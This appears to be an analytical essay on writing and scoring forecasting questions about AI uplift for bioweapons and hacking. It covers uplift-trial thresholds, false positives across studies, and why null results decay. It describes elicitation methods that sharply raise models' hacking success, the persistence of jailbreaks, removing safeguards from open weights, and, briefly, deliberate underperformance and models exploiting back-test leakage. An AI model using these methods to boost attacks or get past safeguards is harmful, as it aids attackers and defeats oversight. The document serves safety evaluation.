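Anthropic had decided that uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3, the level at which its safety policy requires stricter safeguards. It applied those safeguards as a precaution. The trial found that people wrote much better plans with the model, but did not establish that the model was dangerous or that it was safe. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

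If 100% was the highest possible score, this trial could not have reached the 5× threshold. *AI and biological risk* credits the research organisation Epoch AI with noticing that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. The most that any model could have achieved was 4×. Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative threshold, but if that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was impossible too, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. The two thresholds coincide when the control group scores 20% and the AI group scores 100%, which may be roughly what Anthropic had in mind. Once the control group had scored 25%, a forecaster who had bet on this trial reaching 5× could not have won, however much the model helped.

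How much of the gap could be due to luck depends on what the ±13 represents. If it is the spread of individual scores, the averages are fairly precise with about nine people in each group, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 38 points. If it is the standard error of each average, the gap is only about twice its own standard error, which is on the border of conventional statistical significance. The ratio would be even less certain. With the Opus group's score held at 63%, a control score of 38% would give 1.7× and one of 12% would give 5.3×. Ratios based on small control groups are unstable because a few points' difference in the lower score changes the ratio a lot.

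Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a dangerous level, and rule-in tests, which can show that it is above one. Some tests have both kinds of threshold. On two long virology tasks that models attempted on their own, a score below 50% would count towards ruling ASL-3 out and a score above 80% towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts allowed on each. Allowing several attempts makes sense when testing whether a model can do something at all, since an attacker can also try again. Although one score was above the rule-in threshold, Anthropic said only that the scores raised its level of concern.

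It is also unclear how uplift in a trial translates into danger outside it. Anthropic says its own best estimates depend on a probabilistic model. Forecasters surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the Active Site laboratory trial found that AI improved novices' success fivefold.

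### When any study will do

A false positive is a result that shows uplift where there is none. Researchers commonly set their tests so that this happens 5% of the time, which is tolerable for one study. It becomes a problem when a question resolves Yes if any study finds uplift, because every new study is another chance for a false positive.

If AI gives no uplift and each of n independent studies has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 23% with 5 studies, 40% with 10 and 64% with 20.

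A Yes under this rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the initial probability of uplift is 50% and each study has a 60% chance of detecting uplift if it exists. The right-hand column below shows the probability of uplift given only that at least one study was positive.

| Studies | Chance of a Yes if there is no uplift | Probability of uplift after a Yes |
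|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 23% | 81% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |

The contrast is sharper if the forecaster sees all the results. Suppose ten equally good studies of the same model produce one positive and nine nulls. If the uplift were real, about six would probably have been positive, so the probability of uplift falls to about 0.5%, yet the question would still resolve Yes under the any-study rule.

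This calculation would be wrong if the ten studies had tested ten different models. Nine failures with old models are weak evidence against a success with a new one, and the rule of accepting any positive result is meant to catch the one case where AI does help. But the rule also accepts studies that were positive by chance. It works well for tests like The Last Ones, where a false success is unlikely and testers can inspect the run, but badly for averages from small groups.

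The 5% figure is a convention. Many studies use a two-sided test, which divides the 5% between false findings of benefit and false findings of harm. Each study then has a 2.5% chance of falsely finding uplift, and the chance of at least one such finding falls to 12% for 5 studies, 22% for 10 and 40% for 20. But the chance rises again if researchers measure several outcomes and emphasise the best one. The relevant number of studies also includes those that found nothing and were never published.

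Manifold's question about novices and CBRN weapons is vulnerable to this problem because any one of the listed findings is enough to resolve it YES. Five qualifying studies a year for four years would give twenty chances of such a finding. The criterion for government studies is the most vulnerable because it doesn't require replication, and an official red-team exercise may have no control group.

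The entry for journals and conferences is stricter, but its two-model condition for prestigious venues offers less protection than it appears to, because both models may share a control group. In Anthropic's trial, the ratios for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 used the same control-group result of 25%. If that group had been unusually weak by chance, both ratios would have been too high.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, is already a candidate. It reports tests of several models and appears to be the source of the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks. The paper is listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference that the Manifold question names as a prestigious venue. The main worry is the threshold rather than chance, because the question's creator would have to decide whether better answers to biology problems on a computer amount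 to "CBRN capability uplift".

The word "finds" can also be ambiguous. Another Manifold question, *will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?*, resolves Yes if one report similar to two earlier ones finds that people with AI get "far easier access" to such agents, where access means a theoretical plan that experts consider workable. None of the results in one of the earlier reports, by OpenAI, was statistically significant, yet OpenAI interpreted them as showing that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. If a later report had given a similar interpretation of a larger but still insignificant difference, traders could reasonably have disagreed about whether it "found" anything.

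### Guarding against a lucky study

The most effective remedy is replication, which requires a new, independent trial of the same claim to be positive before the original positive counts. This lowers the false-positive rate for each original study from 5% to 0.25%. The chance of a mistaken Yes is then 2.5% with ten original studies and 5% with twenty.

Requiring replication also makes real uplift harder to detect. If each study has 60% sensitivity, the chance that both a study and its replication find uplift is only 36%. Over ten such pairs, however, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, provided that the studies don't all miss uplift for the same reason. In practice, somebody has to pay for a second trial of the same claim and finish it before the deadline. Accepting any two positives from a pool of unrelated studies is a much looser standard, and would produce a mistaken Yes 9% of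 the time with ten studies and 26% with twenty.

A question writer can instead name one study in advance and ignore the rest. This keeps the chance of a false positive at 5% however many other trials take place. But the question can then resolve No even if another team convincingly demonstrates uplift, and the writer needs a rule for what happens if the named study never appears.

Question writers can also correct for the number of studies by requiring stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts, so if ten studies are expected, each would need to meet a 0.5% standard instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false positive would then be just under 5%. If twenty studies appeared, it would rise to nearly 10%. Few question writers can predict how many trials will take place over several years, but a strict standard set at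 the start still prevents false positives far better than the usual one.

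## Why a null result for one model goes out of date

A null result can go out of date even if the model never changes, because people find better ways to use it. Testers might report in March that a model failed to break into a simulated network, and an attacker with better software might succeed with the same model in September. The testers could not have measured this elicitation gap in March without already having the better software. Researchers who get better results later can measure only the gap's minimum size, since somebody else may do even better.

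### Better prompts, tools and memory

A language model only produces text. To let it act, testers connect it to a harness, software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. The harness also limits how many commands the model can issue and how much of its earlier work it can see. A capable model may fail because it reached the command limit or could no longer see what it had already tried.

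Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out, show how large this effect can be, though the benchmark is unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

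OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the model, both published on the same day in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations.

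| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who had only the Standard results could reasonably have concluded that the model was close to its limit, because from medium effort upwards, each increase added less than the one before: 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. But with better memory, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The best result with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so lower spending does not explain the low scores.

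ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models because it gives them all the same conditions. That is sensible for ranking models, but a model's failure under those conditions is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

Security researchers had seen large gains of this kind by 2024. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of better tools helping a model exploit buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark. With a new harness from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several.

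### More attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who fails can try again. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. Testers who make ten attempts will see every one fail 60% of the time, and will then report a null result. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once 99.4% of the time.

Extra attempts help only if the attacker can recognise a success and start again after a failure. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains that hacking often meets both conditions. A decrypted message or a working login shows that the attack succeeded, and attackers who have copied a program onto their own computer can attack it as often as they like. They get fewer chances against an account that locks after several wrong passwords. Laboratory work also usually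 allows fewer attempts, because each one uses up time and materials. Extra attempts therefore probably undermine null results faster in hacking than in biology.

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, measured the effect of extra attempts alongside better prompts and tools. The team, from the non-profit Palisade Research, used InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. These are their results for GPT-4o:

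| Set-up | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Basic harness, one attempt | 26 |
| Basic harness, ten attempts | 43 |
| Better prompts and tools, five attempts | 79 |
| The same, with a stronger model doing the planning | 81 |

GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks at the first attempt. With a 31% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. It solved only about half, so there were many tasks it could not solve with the basic harness however often it tried. With an improved set-up that gave it more commands per task, common hacking tools and a prompt to reason before each action, it solved 79 tasks in half as many attempts.

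Some of the answers were probably in the model's training data. When the Palisade team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. But GPT-4o had the same training data under every set-up, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

### Larger computing budgets

To control costs, testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can read and write per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with larger caps. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

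Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If the pattern held for smaller budgets, the model would almost never have succeeded in a test capped at 1 million tokens.

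Many attackers could afford the larger budget. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers pay more because they must run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may need only one success.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. When the token cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14.

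A low token cap cuts off long tasks first because they need more tokens. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a cap below 30 million tokens. AISI also has six hacking tasks that would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 reliably solved only five of them under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

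Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A tester who uses the same token cap to keep results comparable will therefore tend to underestimate each new generation by more than the last. For models from the past year, AISI found that the growth trend in hacking time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Testers can check whether a token budget was too small by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when they stop, the score is only a lower bound. AISI expected performance on its cyber ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only with the harness tested, as GPT-6 Astra's Standard results show.

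These measurements come from hacking and software, and they may not carry over to biological weapons. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps little when a model gets weak feedback or none. If planning laboratory work also gives a model weak feedback or none, null results in biology may stay valid longer than null results in hacking.

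### Further training

Further training changes a model, but people often keep calling it by the same name. Wei and colleagues describe how attackers could train an open-weight model without outside help. The model attempts practice tasks, software checks which attempts worked, and the attackers train the model on its successes. Wei and colleagues also tried allowing more attempts and more commands per attempt, and letting the model rewrite its own prompts and working methods.

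The imagined attackers had very little computing power, equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. By choosing among these five methods, they could raise the model's success rate on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% relative to where it started, for example from 50% to over 70%. This shows how little computing power someone could need to improve on a published result, though it doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

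The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview give a more direct comparison, assuming that the later one had more training. Only the later one solved Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, partners also received the later checkpoint. A null result for "Mythos Preview" on Cooling Tower in April would therefore have been out of date by May, although nobody had announced a new model.

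### Help from other models

A newer model can supply a step that an older one kept getting wrong. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-4o solved 81 tasks instead of 79 when o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the plan and GPT-4o carried it out. A difference of two tasks could be chance, although Turtayev and colleagues credit the combination with solving several tasks that their earlier set-ups had failed to solve. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes another kind of combination, in which one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against a target.

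Combining models makes it harder to say what any one of them contributed, which is why Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their study. If a 2027 model plans an attack and a 2025 model writes the commands, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether this overturns an earlier null result for the 2025 model. A question writer therefore needs to say whether combinations count. In practice, an attacker with the newer model might not use the old one.

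### How much elicitation is enough

Testers could keep improving prompts and harnesses and raising budgets for as long as they had money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, acknowledges that "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. Google DeepMind aims to find what a model could do with about as much effort as a motivated attacker would make. It thinks the more cautious option of outdoing attackers is probably excessive and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work.

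Redwood's conditions for an upper bound on risk are stricter because they require a red team more capable than the attackers it represents. This is partly because the two approaches have different purposes. A developer with a limited safety budget may reasonably settle for a red team as capable as the attackers. Anyone who wants to conclude that attackers can't get help from a model needs a more capable team, because attackers who make the same effort as the testers may try something different or be luckier.

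Outsiders can judge whether there was such a margin only if they know what the testers did. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document their elicitation and have independent reviewers examine the report and the transcripts of individual runs. It also lists deliberate underperformance by the model as a hypothetical way elicitation could fail, though a less relevant one when the only concern is human misuse.

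### What a model can do and what its users can get

Capability is what a model can do when no safeguard stops it, while access is what users can obtain from it with the safeguards in place. A model that could help with a weapon but refuses every request has the capability but gives users no access to it.

A null result can describe a model with its safeguards or without them, and developers do not always make clear which they mean. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1 405B, but Bowen and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear whether Meta tested the model with or without safeguards. The difference matters a great deal for Llama 3.1 because it is an open-weight model. If the testers had mostly received refusals, they would have learned little about what the model could do for someone who removed the safeguards.

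A later jailbreak gives users access to capabilities the model already had. Safeguards that withstood long testing have later failed when more people attacked them with new ideas. Bowen and colleagues observe that jailbreaks have kept working as both attacks and defences have developed. They conclude that testing a model with its safeguards on gives only a lower bound on the harm users could do.

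*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that it may be impossible to train a model to resist every jailbreak. It compares jailbreaks to images designed to fool image-recognition software, a problem researchers have largely failed to solve after a decade and more than 9,000 papers. With text, it is not even clear how to check whether a model is secure, because searching for the inputs that would defeat it is a hard mathematical problem.

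Access can also fall, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak after discovering it. A question about access therefore needs to specify whether a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon is enough for a Yes. Questions about capability don't have this problem, because later safeguards don't invalidate a demonstration that a model can do something.

### When anyone can download the weights

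A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Releasing them removes most of the difference between what the model can do and what users can get it to do, because users can train the safeguards away. Anyone can also apply any later improvement in harnesses, tools and training methods, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies if one of these makes the model dangerous.

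OpenAI tried to allow for later changes to its gpt-oss models before it released their weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The biology version practised tasks related to creating biological threats, using a web browser, and the hacking version practised capture-the-flag challenges. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level of danger in these areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach High, even with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack".

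This is much stronger evidence than a test of the models as released, because few attackers could have trained them as well as OpenAI could at the time. But training methods improve and spread, and attackers can apply new ones to gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. The tests are evidence of what a very capable team could do in August 2025, so they become less informative as others catch up with that team.

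An old model's null result also matters less once better models are available. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models. Someone might eventually get gpt-oss to carry out such an attack, and a question about gpt-oss would then resolve Yes. But this would add little danger if attackers already had a better model.

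### What a question writer should specify

A question writer who relies on a null result should record its date, the model version and the level of effort. For example, the writer could state that "between 1 and 14 June 2026, the 4 May checkpoint of Model X, with its safeguards disabled, failed to complete the network attack in 20 attempts of 50 million tokens each, using the standard harness and no extra training." Better techniques cannot make this statement false, but they may make it a poor guide to what Model X can do in 2027.

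Forecasters can use the test date to work out which techniques and jailbreaks existed at the time. The version should include the checkpoint and whether the safeguards were on, so that nobody applies the result to a different model with the same name. The level of effort covers the harness, tools, number of attempts, token cap, any extra training, and the testers' skill and time. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from an overly restricted test. It also helps to know whether the success rate was still rising when the testers stopped.

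The writer must also decide whether later evidence about an old model counts. Suppose the question is whether Model X could complete the attack as of 31 December 2026. Every test fails, the question resolves No in January, and in March somebody succeeds using the same checkpoint and a better harness. The model arguably had the capability in December, which would make the No wrong. The writer could keep the question open and arrange re-tests or bounties, but forecasters would then have to allow for techniques not yet invented. The shared blind spot in the earlier calculation partly represents such techniques. If the question is instead whether anyone will demonstrate the attack with Model X by 31 December, the success in March doesn't affect the answer, but a No is weaker evidence about what the model can do.

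## What happens to forecasts when only Yes can come early

### What a default No can mean

Suppose a question resolves Yes if anyone publishes a demonstration of uplift by the end of 2029, and the deadline passes without one. As with Manifold's question about novices, researchers may have run good trials and found no uplift, nobody may have run a suitable trial, or someone may have found uplift and kept the result secret.

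Someone who knows only that the question resolved No can't tell whether good trials found nothing, nobody ran trials, or a positive result stayed secret. The first is evidence against uplift, the second is no evidence either way, and the third means that the model probably does help attackers.

### From the probability of uplift to the probability of a Yes

Forecasters have to allow for all these possibilities in advance, so their forecast depends on much more than whether uplift exists:

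P(Yes) = P(uplift) × P(detected if present) × P(published if detected) + P(no uplift) × P(false positive)

The first term is the chance that uplift exists and somebody finds it and publishes the result before the deadline. The second is the chance that there is no uplift but somebody publishes a result that appears to show it.

A forecaster might believe there is a 60% chance of uplift. If uplift exists, she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will detect it in time and a 70% chance that they will then publish. If it doesn't exist, she thinks there is a 5% chance of a published false positive, though this would be much higher if there were many studies and any one of them could settle the question. Real uplift contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 and false positives contribute 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so her forecast for Yes is 23%.

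If she is right about all these probabilities, 100 such questions will on average turn out like this:

| What happens | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift exists, and someone detects and publishes it | 21 | Yes |
| Uplift exists, and someone detects it but doesn't publish | 9 | No |
| Uplift exists, and nobody detects it | 30 | No |
| No uplift, but someone publishes a false positive | 2 | Yes |
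| No uplift, and no false positive | 38 | No |

She thinks uplift is more likely than not, even though her forecast is 23%. If she were certain of uplift, her forecast would still be only 35%, because she doubts that anyone will both find it and publish the result.

The eventual No is also only weak evidence against uplift, because the model does give uplift in 39 of the 77 questions that resolve No. Learning that the answer was No should lower her belief in uplift only from 60% to 51%, while a Yes would raise it to 91%.

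She could learn more from a No if she knew why it happened. Suppose she got her 50% chance of detection by multiplying a five-in-six chance that someone would run a suitable trial by a 60% chance that the trial would detect uplift if it existed. If she learned that nobody had run one, her belief in uplift should stay at 60%, but if someone had run one and found nothing, it should fall to about 39%. Whoever resolves the question could help by recording which trials took place, even though this doesn't affect the answer.

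Other people could make the same forecast while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who puts only 27% on uplift would also forecast 23% if they thought real uplift had an 80% chance of being detected and, once detected, a 90% chance of being published. So would someone who is 90% sure of uplift but sees only a 25% chance that anyone will detect it and publish the finding.

Changes in a forecast are just as hard to interpret. If a funder announces a large trial and the first forecaster raises her estimate of detection from 50% to 80%, her forecast rises from 23% to 36%. If developers instead stop publishing most of their biological results and she cuts the chance of publication from 70% to 30%, her forecast falls to 11%. Her belief in uplift has not changed in either case, but someone following a chart of her forecasts might conclude that AI had become more dangerous in the first case and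 safer in the second.

The same confusion can affect track records. A forecaster who answered all 100 questions with 60%, because he put 60% on uplift, would look badly overconfident when only 23 resolved Yes. He might have been right about uplift, but that wasn't what he was asked to forecast. Someone who forecast 23% would look perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't show whether she was right to put 60% on uplift, since the man who put it at 27% made the same forecasts.

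The 70% price on Manifold's question about novices and CBRN weapons was an estimate of the chance that a listed finding would appear in time. The chance that AI helps novices could be higher, because findings might stay secret, or lower, because new regulations alone could be enough for a Yes.

### Scores that give an early Yes too much weight

A forecaster who has worked out the right probability of a Yes may still have a reason to report a different one. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and is proper for a single forecast. But forecasts can stand for months, and people revise them, so Metaculus averages each person's score over time. The scoring stays proper only if that average covers the right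 period.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" to illustrate the problem. The question can resolve Yes at any time before 2030, but it can resolve No only when 2030 arrives. If scores were averaged only over the time the question was open, forecasters could start close to 100% and lower their forecasts later. The high forecasts would make up most or all of the average if somebody landed soon, but only a small part of an average lasting years if nobody did.

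Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole period up to the scheduled closing date, even if the question resolves before then. Everybody scores zero for the remaining days. Metaculus calls this score truncation. The zeros don't depend on what anyone forecast, so they don't favour any answer. They stop the days before an early Yes from counting more than they would have if the question had stayed open.

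Suppose a question runs for two equal periods, with a 10% chance of a positive demonstration at the end of the first and, if there hasn't been one, another 10% chance at the end of the second. The chance of a Yes is 10% in the first period and 0.9 × 10% = 9% in the second, which leaves an 81% chance of a No. An honest forecaster would start at 19% and drop to 10% if the first period passed without a demonstration.

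The starting forecast counts for different shares of the final score under the two rules:

| Outcome | Probability | Share if only open time counts | Share with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first period | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Yes in the second period | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| No | 81% | 50% | 50% |

With a logarithmic score, the best forecast is the weighted chance of Yes divided by the sum of the weighted chances of Yes and No. If only open time counts, the weighted chance of Yes is 0.10 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.145, and that of No is 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. The best starting forecast is therefore 0.145/0.55, or 26%, although the forecaster believes the chance of Yes is 19%. With fixed weights, the weighted chance of Yes is 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095, and the best starting forecast is 0.095/0.5, or 19%. In the second period, the best forecast is 10% under both rules.

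Truncation gives forecasters small scores for correctly predicting Yes when a question resolves early. On Metaculus's Baseline score, where a 50% forecast earns zero, an 80% forecast earns 68 points if the answer is Yes, but only 17 if the question resolves a quarter of the way through its planned life. Without truncation, forecasters could raise their expected scores by exaggerating their forecasts, though someone who correctly expected an early demonstration of uplift might still find the small score unfair.

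The distortion can be much larger than seven points. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving No after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the answer is Yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is No, so forecasting 74% for those weeks gives the best expected score. An uplift question could be similar if a major trial was due to report soon after the question opened and no others were planned.

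When Sempere and Lawsen wrote, the public site Good Judgment Open and others using the same software had this flaw. These sites used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, but any other score would have had the same flaw because the weights were wrong. Sempere and Lawsen proposed the same remedy as Metaculus, under which a question that resolves after a tenth of its planned time counts for a tenth as much.

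The effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen thought early forecasts were too high on a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. They didn't think people were consciously gaming the rule, but forecasters who learn from their scores can pick up a bad habit without knowing why it works. One question can't show how common this was, and these forecasters may simply have misjudged Thai politics.

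### Track records before the deadline

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they put at 30% happen, and so on for other probabilities. This is hard to check when some questions have not reached their deadlines. If only Yes can come early, every question answered so far among those has resolved Yes.

Suppose a forecaster correctly puts 19% on each of 100 questions like the two-period one. After the first period, ten have resolved Yes and 90 are still open. Judged only by the ten resolved questions, 19% looks far too low. By the end of the second period, 19 have resolved Yes and 81 No, as forecast.

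The error is harder to notice when old and new questions are mixed. If we add 100 older questions of the same kind, all past their deadlines, with 19 Yeses and 81 Noes, then 29 of the 110 questions with answers are Yeses, or 26%. A perfect forecaster therefore appears to have been seven points too low, while one who exaggerated to 26% would look perfectly calibrated. The faulty scoring rule also gave 26%, because in both cases an early Yes counts twice as much as any other outcome.

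*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates this by simulating 100,000 events that could happen at any time. Its imaginary forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecasts ten times, using only the events whose outcomes were known by then. The forecasts looked too low at every check except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

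He found the same bias in real data from Metaculus. By August 2024 the site had 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no events with known outcomes. Only 35 of these events, or 1.7%, had deadlines after that date. One was the Taliban's capture of the presidential palace in Kabul, which had a deadline of September 2026. Including the 35 raised the frequency of Yes, relative to what the forecasts implied, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large change from so few events, and it would be larger in a collection with a higher share of long-running questions, as one about AI might have.

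Lehmann's simplest remedy is to exclude every question whose deadline falls after the data were collected, even if it has already resolved, which discards real results. Someone checking forecasts about uplift in 2027 would have to leave out the Manifold question about novices even if a demonstration had just settled it. The alternative is to wait for the deadline, which can take decades. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, and Lehmann sees no way of fully checking them before 2038.

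When a decision can't wait, analysts can make an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If they assume it is constant, a 19% forecast for two periods implies 10% for the first, which they can check as soon as that period ends. But the forecaster might have expected most of the risk to come later. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters at the start for a probability for each year, so that nobody has to guess. An uplift question running to 2030 could also ask for yearly probabilities, which would give people some results to check every January.

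Lehmann notes that Metaculus corrects its public track record for this bias. People who download the data or tally their own results have to correct for it themselves.

### Back-tests of AI forecasters

Researchers who test how well language models forecast cannot practically wait years for answers, because new models appear every few months. They often use back-tests instead, giving the model only information from before a past date and asking it questions that have since been settled. A set of settled questions has the same bias towards early Yeses, and a model can use that bias to work out the answers.

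In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain this with a time traveller. If somebody from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because a No would not yet be certain. Logical leakage, as they call this, can also reveal a No. In a back-test run in 2025, the answer to a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could only be No, because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

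The Manifold question about novices would leak its answer in the same way. Suppose researchers in 2027 collect every resolved question about uplift, remove the cancelled ones, and tell a model to answer as if it were 2025. If the Manifold question is among those left, a model that knows it is in a 2027 back-test can deduce that the answer is Yes without knowing anything about biology or AI.

Paleka and colleagues found leaked answers in two existing sets of questions. At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues assembled in 2024 had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% had. If a model averaged a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and a perfect score of 0 on the leaked 10%, it would average 0.18 overall. That difference could decide a close comparison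 between two models, but it couldn't make a poor forecaster look excellent.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that models have exploited these clues. If every model benefits equally, their scores will be too good but their ranking will still be right. But a model that is better at recognising back-tests could rise in the ranking without being better at forecasting.

Their remedy is to keep a question only if the researchers could have verified every possible answer by the date of the back-test. This is essentially Lehmann's rule. It would exclude the Sudan question, however clear the evidence for Yes was, because nobody could verify a No before 2036.

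A related problem is that questions written from old news articles tend to have the answer Yes, because journalists report a successful demonstration of uplift but rarely report that another month has passed without one. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such set, without access to news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, apparently by picking up clues from their wording. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer helps, but many questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked before the event.

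Checking for memorised outcomes would not solve these problems, because a model can deduce an early Yes without having read about the event. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies a different case, in which models may have read about an event in their training data.

### Forecasters who want their points sooner

Score truncation gives each day the correct weight in the final score, but it doesn't change when forecasters receive it. They get their points almost immediately after an early Yes, but may have to wait years if the answer is No. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who care more about earlier points have a reason to exaggerate the chance of a Yes, even under a proper scoring rule.

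How much forecasters overstate the chance of a Yes depends on how impatient they are and how likely an early Yes is. If q is the true probability of a Yes, e is the probability that it comes early, and r is the extra value a forecaster places on an early score, the best forecast is (q + e × r) / (1 + e × r). In the two-period example, q is 0.19 and e is 0.10. A forecaster who values an early score 10% more than a late one (r = 0.1) would report 19.8%, which hardly differs from the true probability. One who values it twice as much (r = 1) would report 26%, because an early Yes counts double.

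Some forecasters are more impatient than that. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on another site, CSET-Foretell. He was considering whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against a large technology company within about five years. He expected many points for a Yes, but by the time a No was settled he probably "wouldn't care about" his Foretell predictions. A forecaster who gave no weight to a late No would do best by reporting a 100% chance of Yes.

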